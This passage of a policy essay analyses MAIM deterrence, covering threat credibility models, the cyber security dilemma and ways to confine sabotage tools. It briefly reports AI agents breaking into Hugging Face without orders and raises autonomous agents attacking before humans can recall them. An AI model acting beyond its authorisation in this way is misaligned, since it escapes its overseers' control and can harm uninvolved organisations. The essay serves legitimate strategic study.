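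AI probably reduces what a state loses by revealing an ordinary software flaw, since there are many and another is easy to find. It helps less when the state would have to reveal an insider it spent years recruiting, or detailed knowledge of how one laboratory's cooling system behaves. Those are harder to replace and may matter more for sabotage. A state therefore loses less by showing that it can get into a rival's systems than by showing that it can do lasting damage.

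### When a threat is enough

Even a rival that believes the threat may decide to take the risk. A simple model shows what the decision depends on.

Let *G* be what the rival gains if its project succeeds, *C* what it loses if sabotage disrupts the project, and *H* what it loses if it halts voluntarily. Let *w* be the chance that the deterring state carries out its threat, and *q* the chance that the sabotage then works. All five are the rival's estimates, because the rival decides whether to halt.

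If the rival goes ahead, sabotage stops it with probability *wq*. Its expected result is (1 − *wq*) × *G* − *wq* × *C*. If it halts, the result is −*H*. Halting is better only if

*wq* > (*G* + *H*) / (*G* + *C*).

Suppose the rival thinks there is a 60% chance that the other side would act and a 90% chance that the sabotage would work. Then *wq* is 0.54. The table shows three cases with invented values.

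| Gain from success (*G*) | Loss if disrupted (*C*) | Loss from halting (*H*) | *wq* needed | Expected result of going ahead | Result of halting | Is *wq* = 0.54 enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 0 | 0.83 | 35.2 | 0 | No |
| 100 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 35.2 | −20 | No |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 0.50 | −8 | 0 | Yes |

When the loss from disruption is 20 and halting brings no loss, the rival goes ahead, mainly because it doubts that the other side will act. Even perfect hacking tools would not deter it, because raising *q* to 100% brings *wq* only to 0.6 when the rival sees a 40% chance that the other side will do nothing. If the tools work 90% of the time, the other side would have to convince the rival that there was at least a 93% chance of action to deter it.

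Better cyber tools can still help if they make action more likely. If a rival puts the chance of a missile strike at 20%, even a strike certain to work has a *wq* of only 0.2. A less reliable cyberattack would deter more if the rival thought it three times as likely to be launched and it worked more than a third of the time. This fits Hendrycks's case for cyber tools, that governments would be more willing to use them than missiles.

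When a rival would lose as much by halting as by being sabotaged, the threshold is 1. It then loses nothing by going ahead, since the worst that can happen is what would certainly happen if it stopped. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, three analysts at RAND, a research organization that often advises the American military, made this objection to MAIM soon after the proposal appeared. In a passage of *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025) that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they argue that a state's loss from halting would be "essentially the same" as from a MAIM attack, since either way it loses the program.

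The objection holds only if a state loses about as much by halting as by being sabotaged. A state that halts can keep its data centers and use them for ordinary products, while a state that is sabotaged may lose the hardware too. A state also loses much less by halting if the other side halts as well, since neither then has to fear that its rival will win. Delaney thinks that if China were worried enough to sabotage American projects, it would probably accept limits on its own projects in exchange for an American slowdown. A state has much less reason to obey a threat from a rival that keeps racing, because halting would mean giving up its best chance of avoiding domination.

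Raising the loss from disruption to 100 is enough to deter the rival, but a great power may not lose that much from a wrecked data center. In that case, the deterring state would have to threaten something beyond the project. MIRI likewise concludes that MAIM would probably have to rely on broader punishment, which it considers far more dangerous than denial. Broader punishment is also less believable. If the larger threat reduced the rival's estimate of *w* from 60% to 55%, *wq* would fall to 0.495 and the rival would go ahead.

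The model so far assumes that successful sabotage takes away the whole gain, but sabotage may only delay a project. If a delay removes half of the rival's gain and the loss from disruption is still 100, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.67 (100 / (50 + 100)), so a *wq* of 0.54 is no longer enough. If the loss from disruption is only 20, the threshold is 1.43, so even certain sabotage would not deter the rival.

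Delaney's estimates suggest how far a real threat might fall short of the threshold. They give a 70% chance that China would fear disempowerment and a 60% chance that it would then cause a six-month delay, or a 42% chance of both. An American president who accepted these figures would put *wq* at about 0.42, below the threshold in every row of the table. The threat would be weaker still because a six-month delay is less than the complete loss of the gain.

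Real leaders don't calculate like this. MIRI notes that governments are often risk-averse, so a high chance of losing a huge investment might deter one even when the average outcome favored going ahead. But Libicki argues that the leaders who most need deterring, those inclined to aggression, tend to be optimistic about a confrontation. If a cyberattack's effect is uncertain, they can tell themselves it won't work. He adds that Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941 were also pessimistic about their future if they did nothing. In the model, such leaders underestimate *wq* and overestimate *H*, and both errors make them harder to deter.

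### Doubts about will and retaliation

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, think that rivals would have good reason to doubt a state's will to sabotage them. They worry most that the victim could deter the saboteur. In 2018 the first Trump administration declared in its review of nuclear policy that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. If China hacked an American AI project, it might risk nuclear war, and a missile strike on a data center would probably be riskier still. China's leaders could decide that they would rather risk American domination than nuclear war.

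They also argue that a state can't convincingly threaten an attack that it doubts will succeed. A nuclear weapon reliably destroys its target, but nobody knows how well sabotage of an AI project would work. It is also uncertain whether a state could strike back after losing an AI race, whereas submarines can deliver nuclear retaliation after a surprise attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM relies on preemption, so a state needn't preserve the means to strike back. This is a good reply to the worry about surviving a first strike, but a weaker one to doubts about whether a state would be willing to act, because a state that acts first still has to consider what its victim will do next.

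MAIM's defenders cite American warnings of a nuclear response to cyberattacks as an example of a vague red line that deters, but this example makes it harder for them to argue that MAIM's own threat is believable. If those warnings work, they might also stop a rival from blacking out a data center by attacking the power plant beside it, one of the steps on MAIM's escalation ladder. Both sides in the debate rely on the same policy, which supports the claim that threats of retaliation can restrain hackers, including those trying to carry out MAIM.

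Libicki notes that the United States has endorsed a UN expert group's rule against attacking critical infrastructure in peacetime. Attacking the power supply of a Chinese data center might break that rule, which gives Beijing a reason to doubt that Washington would do it. But Libicki also notes that governments with little respect for the rule may not expect Americans to keep it either.

Researchers also disagree about whether threatening to sabotage AI development is aggression. Rehman and colleagues call such threats "unilateral and coercive." Hendrycks and Khoja say this describes the attempt to gain total dominance, and that stopping that attempt is self-defense. They expect opinion to change as governments grasp the danger, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. If they are right, *w* will rise over time. But Wildeford and Delaney doubt that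 governments will be confident enough about the danger to act in time, and a threat that becomes believable only after superintelligence arrives comes too late to deter its development.

Instead of backing down, Washington could promise massive retaliation for any sabotage, harden its AI projects, and make their progress hard to judge. Wildeford and Delaney, who describe this strategy, call it risky, though not obviously riskier than a MAIM regime without clear agreements on red lines. In a later review, Delaney estimates a 60% chance that the United States would back down once China had begun effective sabotage. Combined with the 42%, this gives about a 25% chance that MAIM would slow AI development by six months or more.

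### Whether the test asks too much

Hendrycks and Khoja think that critics like MIRI and RAND set the bar too high, since a threat that can't stop a rival may still push it toward less risky methods. The model supports this argument. In the first row of the table, the threat fails and the rival expects 35.2 from going ahead. If the rival could instead develop AI more slowly, without an intelligence recursion, and gain 40 with no risk of sabotage, it would choose the slower method. In the formula, giving up the recursion now has a loss of −40, so the threshold falls from 0.83 to 0.5, which is low enough for the same threat to change how the rival runs its project.

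This works only if the slower method is attractive to the rival and the rival can show that it is using that method. A rival that expects to gain only 30 from the slower method would still choose the recursion. The saboteur must also be able to tell the two methods apart, which is the hardest part of spying on AI projects.

Hendrycks and Khoja add that if, after several rounds of escalation, a rival hardens its projects and refuses to negotiate or allow any transparency, other states will know that its intentions are hostile and can justify stronger measures. This inference seems too quick, because laboratories also need protection from thieves and foreign spies, and a state that has just suffered sabotage would want better security whatever its intentions.

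A state might also reduce *G*, the rival's gain, without disrupting anything. A reply under Wildeford and Delaney's essay suggests counting the theft of a model's weights as a MAIM attack, because it narrows the gap between the two countries. The thief needs access but doesn't have to damage anything, so it can keep the theft secret and still benefit. But theft spreads dangerous AI to another country, so it doesn't restrain anyone.

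### Convincing a rival that halting is safe

Lonergan, a political scientist at Columbia University, follows the strategist Thomas Schelling in arguing that a deterrent threat has to include reassurance, meaning that the rival must believe it will escape punishment if it complies. The debate over MAIM often neglects this requirement.

In the third row of the table, the threat works by a narrow margin, because the rival expects −8 from going ahead and 0 from halting. If a state that halts still has a 10% chance of being sabotaged, because of a false alarm or because its enemy doesn't trust it, the expected result of halting falls to −10 and the rival goes ahead.

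According to Lonergan, autonomous systems can make a threat more credible if the state can signal that it has them, and speed makes an attack harder to stop. But they can also weaken reassurance, because a rival may not believe that complying will protect it if AI agents can attack before anyone calls them off. Even uncertainty about whether humans could call them off would weaken reassurance. Cyber Command's promise never to release a tool that operates without human control might therefore help deterrence as well as safety, if China believed it.

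Lonergan also doubts that threats are a good way to stop states from developing superintelligence. Threats work best when the state making them can describe what it wants to prevent, and nobody can describe a future superintelligence or say reliably when a rival is about to build one. It may be easier to deter particular uses of military AI in particular situations, just as great powers have had more success deterring specific cyberattacks than hacking in general. But she allows that credible threats to the things AI development depends on, such as chips, electricity and data centers, might influence a rival.

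The target of the threat may also be a company. Lonergan notes that private firms build most advanced AI and may want different things from their governments. A company can't threaten nuclear retaliation, its investors may be easily frightened, and sabotage that hit it alone would help its domestic competitors. It might therefore take the threat more seriously than its government does.

Some RAND researchers want to rely less on threats. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want to make America's AI industry resilient enough to withstand attacks, so that rivals have less reason to launch them. In the model, assurance reduces what a state loses by halting, which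 makes restraint easier, while resilience lowers the chance that sabotage works, which weakens MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja instead want states to avoid hardening their AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, so that the projects remain vulnerable enough for the threat to work.

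## Preparing sabotage without seeming to prepare an attack

A rival may believe a threat of sabotage and still mistake the preparations for those of a wider attack. Suppose American hackers have hidden access to a Chinese power station so that Washington could shut down the data center beside it. The same access would let them black out the homes, hospitals and military bases that the station supplies. A Chinese official who discovered the hackers would have no particular reason to think that the data center was their target.

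### The security dilemma

Political scientists call the general problem the security dilemma. As Jervis (1978) explains in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, many steps that make one state safer make others less safe. A household can put bars on its windows without alarming its neighbors, but states can rarely protect themselves without alarming others. Between the world wars, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy that large could also cut off Japan's trade. Britain's prime minister assured the Japanese that nobody wanted their country to be insecure, but this did not change what the navy could do.

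According to Jervis, the severity of the dilemma depends on two things. The first is whether attacking is easier than defending. If it is, a state gets more safety from a dollar spent on attack than on defense, and does better to strike first in a crisis. The second is whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. If they can, a peaceful state can build fortifications, which cannot be used to invade, and a state that buys heavy mobile guns gives its neighbors time to prepare. Combining these two factors gives four situations.

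| | Attack is easier | Defense is easier |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive weapons look alike** | "Doubly dangerous" | The dilemma remains, but states may all be able to feel safe |
| **They look different** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible and peaceful states must watch for it | "Doubly stable" |

Jervis thought that Europe before 1914 came close to the doubly dangerous case. Leaders believed that attack had a large advantage and saw little difference between preparing to attack and preparing to defend. Once war seemed likely, each had a strong reason to mobilize first.

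MAIM has a special difficulty, because under it even a state that only wants to preserve the status quo must threaten to attack. Jervis discusses a close parallel. After the First World War, France was committed to protecting its Eastern European allies, which it could do only by invading Germany. An army capable of this could also invade for other reasons, and the Germans could not be sure what a later French government would want. Similarly, a state that can sabotage a dangerous AI project can also sabotage a harmless one.

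Cyber tools are hard to recognize as defensive by Jervis's tests for telling offensive weapons from defensive ones. He observes that weapons that depend on surprise are almost always offensive, and a hidden way into a network works only while the target does not know about it. Defensive measures can also look threatening, because when peace rests on each side's ability to hurt the other, a country that makes itself invulnerable can attack without fear of retaliation. This was one reason for the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses, which Hendrycks and colleagues cite when they propose similar understandings against fortifying large data centers. Under MAIM, a laboratory that tightens its security against thieves can therefore appear to be preparing a bid for dominance, and a foreign agency that breaks into the laboratory's network to check on its work can appear to be preparing an attack.

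### Why an intruder's purpose is hard to read

*The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (Buchanan, 2017) extends Jervis's idea to hacking. Buchanan argues that serious operations take time to prepare. An army can build missiles at home and send them abroad when it needs them, but hackers who want to do significant damage to a particular target usually have to enter its network beforehand, study how it works, and sometimes test their code on a replica. He stresses that this is true even of a state that wants the option only as a deterrent, so it has to break in long before it decides whether to attack.

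Access gained for spying can also be used for sabotage. Attackers have wiped the data of companies such as Sony and the oil producer Aramco, and according to Buchanan they needed no more access than a spy would. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, agrees that victims struggle to tell a campaign meant to do damage from ordinary espionage, and adds that the intruder may not have decided which it is.

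States even break into foreign computers for purely defensive reasons. Buchanan recounts a case from Edward Snowden's leaked documents in which the National Security Agency (NSA), to learn more about a group of Chinese hackers, broke into five of the computers they worked from. The NSA found the group's new tools and information on its future targets, including biographies of senior White House officials, and American defenders used what they learned to block later attacks. But if the Chinese had discovered the intrusion, they could not have known that its purpose was defensive.

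A government that discovers an intruder therefore has to guess the intruder's purpose. Buchanan expects its guess to depend on how far it trusts the other state, how important the network is, and how dangerous it thinks hacking is in general. It may decide that the intruder is preparing for a remote contingency, or that an attack is about to begin and it should act first. A review in Lawfare describes the result as a cycle in which states break into foreign networks whenever they can and feel threatened when others do the same.

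MAIM would give governments another reason to break into a rival AI developer's network, because the best evidence about the rival's project is probably there. A government might break in just to confirm that it had no need to attack. But the developer's security staff would find intruders who could read its training plans and might be able to corrupt the training.

Buchanan's book drew some objections in *Roundtable 10-6* (Nye, Kollars and colleagues, 2018), a published discussion among scholars. Contributor Rebecca Slayton doubts that hacking favors the attacker in general. Getting into a network connected to the internet is much easier than getting into an isolated one in a hostile country, so she thinks it depends on who is attacking whom. She also notes that officials who say attackers have the advantage are often asking for money and authority to attack. Buchanan agreed that targets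 differ, but replied that leaders act on what they believe, and many senior officials believe attackers have the advantage.

The exchange matters for deciding which of Jervis's four situations applies to AI laboratories. Offensive and defensive access look alike, which rules out the two situations where they can be told apart. Whether attack is easier than defense is uncertain, since no public test has pitted AI agents against a well-guarded laboratory. But leaders who assume the worst may behave as if it is, which would put them in the case Jervis calls doubly dangerous.

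### One foothold seen from both sides

In a hypothetical case, American intelligence suspects that a Chinese company is close to automating its AI research. The president does not want to rely on missiles and orders Cyber Command to prepare a way to cut power to the company's data center. The data center's own network is well guarded, so Cyber Command's hackers break into the network of the regional grid operator, which controls the substation that powers the site.

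This looks restrained in Washington. The order covers a single substation, which nobody may sabotage without the president's approval, and officials hope nobody will have to. They regard the access as an alternative to war.

A technician in China finds unfamiliar code on the grid operator's machines. Investigators work out roughly how long it has been there and which equipment it could reach, and find that some of it resembles earlier American tools. They cannot see the president's order, but they know the grid operator also supplies a port and a naval base.

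The investigators would then search other utilities, ministries and telephone companies for more intrusions. If they looked hard enough, they might well find old American spying that has nothing to do with AI, and together the discoveries would resemble a campaign. They might also capture an AI agent that the Americans left behind. Lohn suggests that defenders could question such an agent, or watch it in an isolated test system, to learn what it would do. He warns that this reveals little if the attacker could have sent it new instructions at any time.

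Beijing can respond by removing the code, moving the company's work to a better-protected site, and hacking into the American grid as insurance. All of this could be defensive. But American analysts would see a suspicious AI project move out of sight while Chinese hackers broke into American power companies, and some would conclude that China was racing for superintelligence and preparing for war.

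American officials explain Volt Typhoon's hidden access to American infrastructure as Chinese preparation for a war in the Pacific, though China denies any part in it. If China had wanted the access to deter an American bid for superintelligence, the officials would have found much the same thing in American networks and would probably have explained it the same way.

The place where an intruder is found can still be evidence of its purpose. Suppose Beijing thinks, before any investigation, that 70% of foreign intruders want to steal secrets, 20% want to back a threat against AI projects, and 10% are preparing for war. The second column of the table gives invented probabilities that each kind of intruder would be in a given place. The other columns show what Beijing should believe after finding an intruder there, according to Bayes' rule.

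| Where Beijing finds the intruder | Chance that a thief, a saboteur and a war planner would be there | Theft | Sabotage threat | War |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI laboratory's office network | 50%, 50%, 10% | 76% | 22% | 2% |
| A cloud provider with government customers | 30%, 30%, 40% | 68% | 19% | 13% |
| The power grid | 2%, 30%, 60% | 10% | 45% | 45% |

Finding an intruder in the laboratory makes war look less likely to Beijing, because a war planner would have little interest in it. Thieves and saboteurs would be equally interested in the laboratory, so theft remains 3.5 times as likely as sabotage, as it was before the discovery. Without other evidence, Beijing relies on what it already thought of the Americans, which is Buchanan's point about trust.

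Discovering an intruder in its power grid raises the probability Beijing assigns to war preparations from 10% to 45%. If relations were already so bad that Beijing had started at 30% for war, 55% for theft and 15% for sabotage, the same discovery would raise it to 76%. *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM, suggests attacking cooling and power systems partly because this would be less escalatory than missiles. That may be true of the attack itself, if it only shuts down a data center. But preparing it is more alarming than preparing to corrupt a training run, and the preparation could last for years.

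### The deterrent as a superweapon

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a state with advanced AI might build "superweapons", including a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy all of another country's critical infrastructure. They class it as "subnuclear", meaning that its owner could subdue other states without removing their ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Their appendix also lists highly sophisticated cyberattacks among three critical capabilities that should guide policy.

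Yet the same paper recommends that states expand their arsenals of cyberattacks. A state that followed this advice could end up with something close to the weapon the paper warns rival states about. Those rivals could then use the paper's own reasoning to justify sabotaging that state's AI program.

Hendrycks and his coauthors have a partial answer. They most want to deter a bid for a "strategic monopoly", which would overturn the nuclear balance, and a weapon against infrastructure would not do that. Their list of critical capabilities also serves other purposes, such as deciding which models to keep away from terrorists. So they do not say that a state should sabotage every project that produces a model that is good at hacking.

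Recent events suggest that governments don't treat hacking ability alone as a red line either. OpenAI has rated two of its released models "Critical" for cyber capability, and officials say the American government has tested whether Anthropic's Mythos can break into protected foreign networks. There is no public evidence that China has tried to sabotage either company in response. This is only weak evidence of restraint, because the public wouldn't see successful covert sabotage. China may also have held back because its hackers couldn't do more.

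If cyber capability became a red line, MAIM would be hard to sustain, because both sides would have to cross the line to enforce it. The paper comes close to raising this problem when it rejects the idea of voluntarily halting AI development once models acquire dangerous abilities such as hacking. It notes that militaries want those abilities.

### Where a sabotage tool would stop

A tool for disrupting one AI project differs from a weapon against a whole country mainly in how many targets it can reach. Both require software flaws, access to the targets, and enough knowledge of the equipment to break it.

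Software flaws are the least helpful in distinguishing preparing sabotage from preparing a wider attack. Hendrycks and colleagues gauge MAIM by the number of zero-days that could disable a major AI project. But a zero-day in a widely used product exposes every organization that relies on it, including ministries and power companies. A government that scored well on this measure would also have many ways to break into its rival's government and civilian organizations.

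Owners can also lose control of tools built on such flaws. Sebenius (2017) reported in June that a ransomware attack had spread across the globe, the second in two months, using tools that hackers were believed to have stolen from the NSA. The tools worked against a great many organizations, and Lohn puts the losses from the attack, which became known as NotPetya, in the billions of dollars.

The need for access to a target and knowledge of it has set a better limit on what a cyber tool can attack. Buchanan says that hackers cannot easily redirect a tool tailored to one target, and Stuxnet's makers had to learn how the machines at a particular plant behaved. On this view, an arsenal that can disable one data center could not disable a country.

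AI could weaken this boundary by making each additional target cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's work on its test network typically cost $168, and at that rate a hundred such networks would cost $16,800. Real targets would be harder, since the model faced no defenders and did not have to break any machinery. Even so, the cost of skilled labor may stop being much of a limit on how many targets a state can prepare to attack.

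Infrastructure may also be an easier target than a frontier AI laboratory. Hendrycks and colleagues describe power and water systems that run on unpatched software for years or decades because operators cannot interrupt them or the manufacturer has gone out of business. They give the example of hackers who force sudden shifts in electrical load until transformers burn out, and say replacements can take years. A state with tools good enough to get into a well-guarded laboratory can probably get into many power companies. A method that destroys the transformer beside a data center might also destroy others of the same type.

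The clearest remaining difference between a sabotage force and a weapon against a whole country is what the state has prepared. The weapon would need access to many power grids, or a way to get it very quickly, and plans to use it all at once, while the sabotage force would need access to only a handful of sites. A rival could in principle tell which one it faces by counting the footholds it finds, but it would never know how many it had missed.

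### Whether rivals tolerate it

States have spied on one another for centuries, usually without going to war over it. Jon Lindsay, another contributor to the roundtable, argues that hacking might even calm relations between states. A state that uses its access to do damage is likely to lose that access, so it is often better off collecting secrets. American and Soviet spies worked constantly against each other during the Cold War, and Lindsay thinks this taught each government what the other cared about, which helped them avoid more damaging fights.

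The record so far mostly supports Lindsay. Buchanan conceded in 2018 that no state had ever answered a cyberattack with a military strike. In 2025 Lohn still found that states mostly responded to hacking with more hacking, and sometimes with arrests and sanctions.

But governments have also misread the intrusions they found. In 1998 American officials feared that a series of break-ins at military networks, which they called Solar Sunrise, might precede a crippling attack by Iraq. The hackers were three teenagers and a 20-year-old. In the same period, a deputy defense secretary told Congress that a Russian spying campaign meant the country was "in the middle of a cyber war." Neither mistake led to a conflict, though Buchanan worries about what would happen if a similar one came during a crisis.

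The peaceful record also comes from cases where states chose hacking to avoid escalation. Lindsay says hacking appeals most to states that want to stay below the level at which the victim would retaliate. Under MAIM, states would use the same methods over something both sides might see as a matter of survival. Jervis explains that a state that could survive being cheated can wait for better evidence, whereas one that expects ruin has to act on an ambiguous sign. His example is the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, in which supporters of a crash program thought catastrophe was nearly certain if the Soviets got it first.

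War games give mixed evidence about how officials would react. In a series that Jacquelyn Schneider ran with American policymakers and military personnel, players avoided cyber operations early in a crisis because they seemed too provocative. Later in the crisis, they preferred conventional weapons, which they thought would work better. In the tabletop exercises about superintelligence that a MIRI author described, players readily sabotaged one another in secret. Those exercises were closer to the situation considered here, but Schneider's players were more like the people who would make such decisions. Her results at least cast doubt on the assumption that officials will see a cyberattack as a mild first step.

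### Whether mutual vulnerability steadies them

Jervis gives some support to the idea that rivals can be safe because each can hurt the other. Defense against nuclear weapons is practically impossible, but neither side gains by attacking, since the victim could still destroy the attacker. He regards this as equivalent to defense having the advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that vulnerable AI projects will have a similar effect.

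The comparison depends on weapons that survive a first strike. Missiles on submarines are hard to find, so a country can wait to use them. Jervis warns that vulnerable weapons, such as unprotected bombers, pressure their owner to use them before the enemy destroys them. Hidden access to a network is more like the bombers, because defenders may find it and remove it. Suppose a foothold would work 80% of the time if a state used it today, and defenders have a 20% chance of finding it each month. The chance that it works falls to 41% after three months and 21% after six. In a crisis, when defenders search harder, the state would feel more pressure to act at once.

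AI might let hackers break in and do damage within hours. Lohn reasons that they would then not need to hide in a rival's systems beforehand, or fear losing a foothold they could easily replace. Rivals would find fewer intruders whose intentions they could misread. But they would also have less warning, because preparations inside their networks are among the few signs that an attack is coming.

In an earlier study, CSET, the Georgetown University research center where Lohn works, expected AI to have the opposite effect. The study examined networks defended by machine learning. To fool such a defense reliably, an attacker has to know a specific flaw in it, and the best way to find or create one may be to break in while the defender is still developing the system. Defenders in turn may need to break into the attacker's network to learn which trick to expect. The study is admittedly speculative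 and predates today's AI agents.

Lohn is probably right about breaking in, given how quickly models now take over test networks. But a saboteur who wants to ruin a training run unnoticed still has to study it first. MAIM also requires months of spying to find out whether a project has crossed the line. Lohn expects espionage to continue however good AI becomes, and expects states to be able to turn most of it into attacks. So the footholds that alarm a rival would remain, even if saboteurs no longer needed them.

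### Whether a clear ladder prevents misreading

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make the escalation ladder and their readiness to climb it common knowledge, so that nobody mistakes sabotage for the start of a war. This could well help after an attack. If a data center fails but nearby hospitals keep their power, a government that knows the ladder has good reason to believe the attacker wanted only to stop the AI project. Lindsay and Buchanan both think that awareness of the cybersecurity dilemma may help to reduce it.

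The ladder is much less useful to a government that finds an unused foothold in its networks. The intruder could cite the ladder as an innocent explanation, but a state preparing for war would do the same. China could say that Volt Typhoon was there to deter American superintelligence, and American officials would have no way to check. An announced policy of sabotage might even make war preparations easier to excuse.

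The lower steps of the ladder are also secret by design. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend some cyberattacks because they leave few overt signs, but they also warn that hard-to-trace attacks raise the risk of escalation between great powers. The roundtable's Nina Kollars sees one advantage in uncertainty about who is responsible, because a government may hesitate to retaliate when the hackers might not work for a state.

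It may also blame a state that had nothing to do with the attack. Nobody ordered OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face, and OpenAI was slow to recognize them as its own. If they had broken into a Chinese laboratory instead, Beijing might have had to decide which step of the American escalation ladder the break-in represented before anyone in the United States knew about it.

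## Limiting the tools to deterrence

To keep its threat of sabotage without alarming its rivals, a state could build only the tools the threat requires and promise not to use them for anything else. Some tools would be easier than others to reserve for this purpose, and the promise would reassure a rival only if the rival could verify it.

### Testing each component

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) collects papers on whether rivalry over advanced AI makes war more likely. Two contributors, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, ask why governments have managed to limit some technologies and not others. They look at how easily outsiders can distinguish military from civilian uses, and how widely the technology is used across the economy and the armed forces. States accepted nuclear inspectors partly because a visit to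 a power plant reveals little about a country's conventional forces. AI's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and it is used widely in both the economy and the armed forces. Vaynman and Volpe therefore place it in a "dead zone" for arms control, where inspectors could not check compliance without learning secrets the host needs to keep.

This test is harder for sabotage tools to pass, because a rival would have to distinguish one military use from another. The table shows whether each component has other military uses, whether a state could confine it to deterring AI projects, and whether a rival could see that the state had done so.

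| Component | Other military uses | Could a state confine it? | Could a rival see that? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Many for satellites, few for an informant in a laboratory | Partly | Partly, since it can track satellites |
| Analysis software | Finding targets of any kind | Partly, by restricting its data | No |
| Access | Few for a foothold in a laboratory, many for one in a power grid | Yes | Only from the footholds it finds |
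| Disruptive tools | Few for code that attacks AI training, many for flaws in common software | Yes, for the specialized ones | No |
| Underlying model | Nearly all kinds of hacking | Hardly | No |
| Operators | Nearly all kinds of hacking | Only by orders, which can change | No |

Disruptive tools vary the most in how easily they can be limited to deterrence. Among other attacks, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest disrupting the software that handles faulty GPUs, the chips used to train AI. Code that did this would be useless against a radar station or a bank, though it might work against a data center where the rival's armed forces train their own AI. They also recommend using iPhone flaws to spy on AI companies, but the same flaws would give access to the phones of ministers and generals.

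The model and its operators are the hardest to confine to deterrence. A model that can break into a guarded AI laboratory can probably break into a defense ministry, and a commander can quickly reassign the operators. A state could reserve specialized code and footholds in laboratories for deterrence, but it has to keep them secret, so it cannot use them to reassure anyone.

Vaynman and Volpe think governments can choose to make military technology visibly different from civilian technology. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed space rockets and long-range missiles in much the same way. By the 1970s the missiles sat in hardened underground silos, while space agencies still launched liquid-fueled rockets from above ground. Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would give military AI recognizable features, such as distinct hardware,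 isolated networks or digital watermarks. This might work for drones and missiles, but not for a hidden foothold in a rival's network, because the mark would show defenders what to remove.

### Rules about targets, approval and models

A government can also restrict how its forces use multipurpose tools. A restriction may make sabotage less likely to work, but it can also make leaders more willing to order it. In the model of deterrence used earlier, a limit that cut the chance of success from 90% to 60% would not weaken deterrence if it raised the chance of action from 60% to 90%, because the overall chance of successful sabotage would stay at 54%.

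The easiest targets to rule out are the systems that control a rival's nuclear weapons. Nobody trains frontier AI on them, so the deterring state doesn't need to attack them, and leaving them alone avoids the intrusions most likely to make a rival fear a nuclear first strike. But hackers could still disrupt these systems by accident, because they may not know everything a network serves. For example, a substation beside a data center might also supply a missile base.

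Ruling out attacks on civilian infrastructure would weaken deterrence more. The example ladder in *Superintelligence Strategy* puts cyberattacks on data centers and on their power plants on the same step, and this rule would forbid the attacks on power plants. The rule would also need to define civilian infrastructure carefully, because most AI data centers are themselves civilian property. It would weaken deterrence less if each large data center had its own power supply far from any town. *Superintelligence Strategy* already recommends remote sites, comparing them to the missile silos that the superpowers placed away from cities.

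A ban on hacking power grids would also make it easier to interpret the discovery of an intruder. In the earlier illustration, Beijing found an intruder in its grid and thought a sabotage threat and war preparations were each 45% likely. If Beijing knew that American saboteurs stayed out of power grids, it would put war preparations at roughly 80% and theft at roughly 20%. It would also find about 45% fewer intruders there. Alarms would be rarer but more serious, so a state that adopted the ban would have a strong reason to obey it.

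Requiring human approval can also make a threat of retaliation less credible, because the person who must approve the attack may lose their nerve. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, notes that the most extreme way to make such a threat credible is to automate it, as in the doomsday machine that the strategist Herman Kahn imagined. For MAIM, the loss of credibility seems small if an intelligence recursion takes months, because a president can then spend a day deciding. Approval also gives somebody a chance to catch a false alarm, as officials did with the Chinese ship, if they go back to the evidence.

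Deciding which acts need approval is harder. A rule that covered only the final attack would miss the break-in months earlier, which a rival is likely to discover, while one that covered every break-in would send senior officials more requests than they could review. A sensible compromise might require high-level approval to enter any network that serves something besides the AI project.

A rival could not watch this process. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which considers how a country with a large lead in AI might reassure others, lists several institutional measures, including internal rules for using AI, special access programs (secret programs that few people are allowed to know about) and war powers. War powers legislation is probably the most visible of these, since foreign governments can read it. Special access programs might prevent misuse, but their secrecy means they would do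 little to reassure a rival.

A state could also do its hacking with an older model, but its threats would probably be much less credible. GPT-6 Astra could take over the UK AI Security Institute's hardest test network, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol could not. An AI laboratory would be especially hard to hack with an old model because it can defend itself with a new one. *Against racing to AGI* suggests that frontier projects may have so many AIs fixing bugs that even a determined state would struggle to get in. Skilled people could do some of what the older model can't, as Stuxnet's makers did without modern AI.

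*Demonstrating Restraint* lists ways to limit the model itself. One is hardware that prevents AI from having certain capabilities. Another is to write sovereignty into model specs, developers' documents on how their models should behave, presumably so that models would refuse to help subvert another country. An AI agent that refused to hack foreign power grids could still be very good at hacking laboratories. But OpenAI and the institute both weakened or removed models' safeguards for testing, and outsiders could not know whether a military had done the same.

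### Satellites and the 1972 treaties

Cold War arms control also had to work between governments that did not trust each other's promises. In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defenses, and an interim agreement that froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Neither agreement provided for on-site inspections. Each side checked the other's compliance with its own "national technical means", chiefly reconnaissance satellites. Both promised not to interfere with the other's means or obstruct them through deliberate concealment.

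These satellites were military intelligence systems, and the pictures that let American analysts count Soviet missiles also helped American planners target them. The treaties still protected the satellites, because without them neither government would have trusted the limits. This is the best precedent for using military tools to support restraint.

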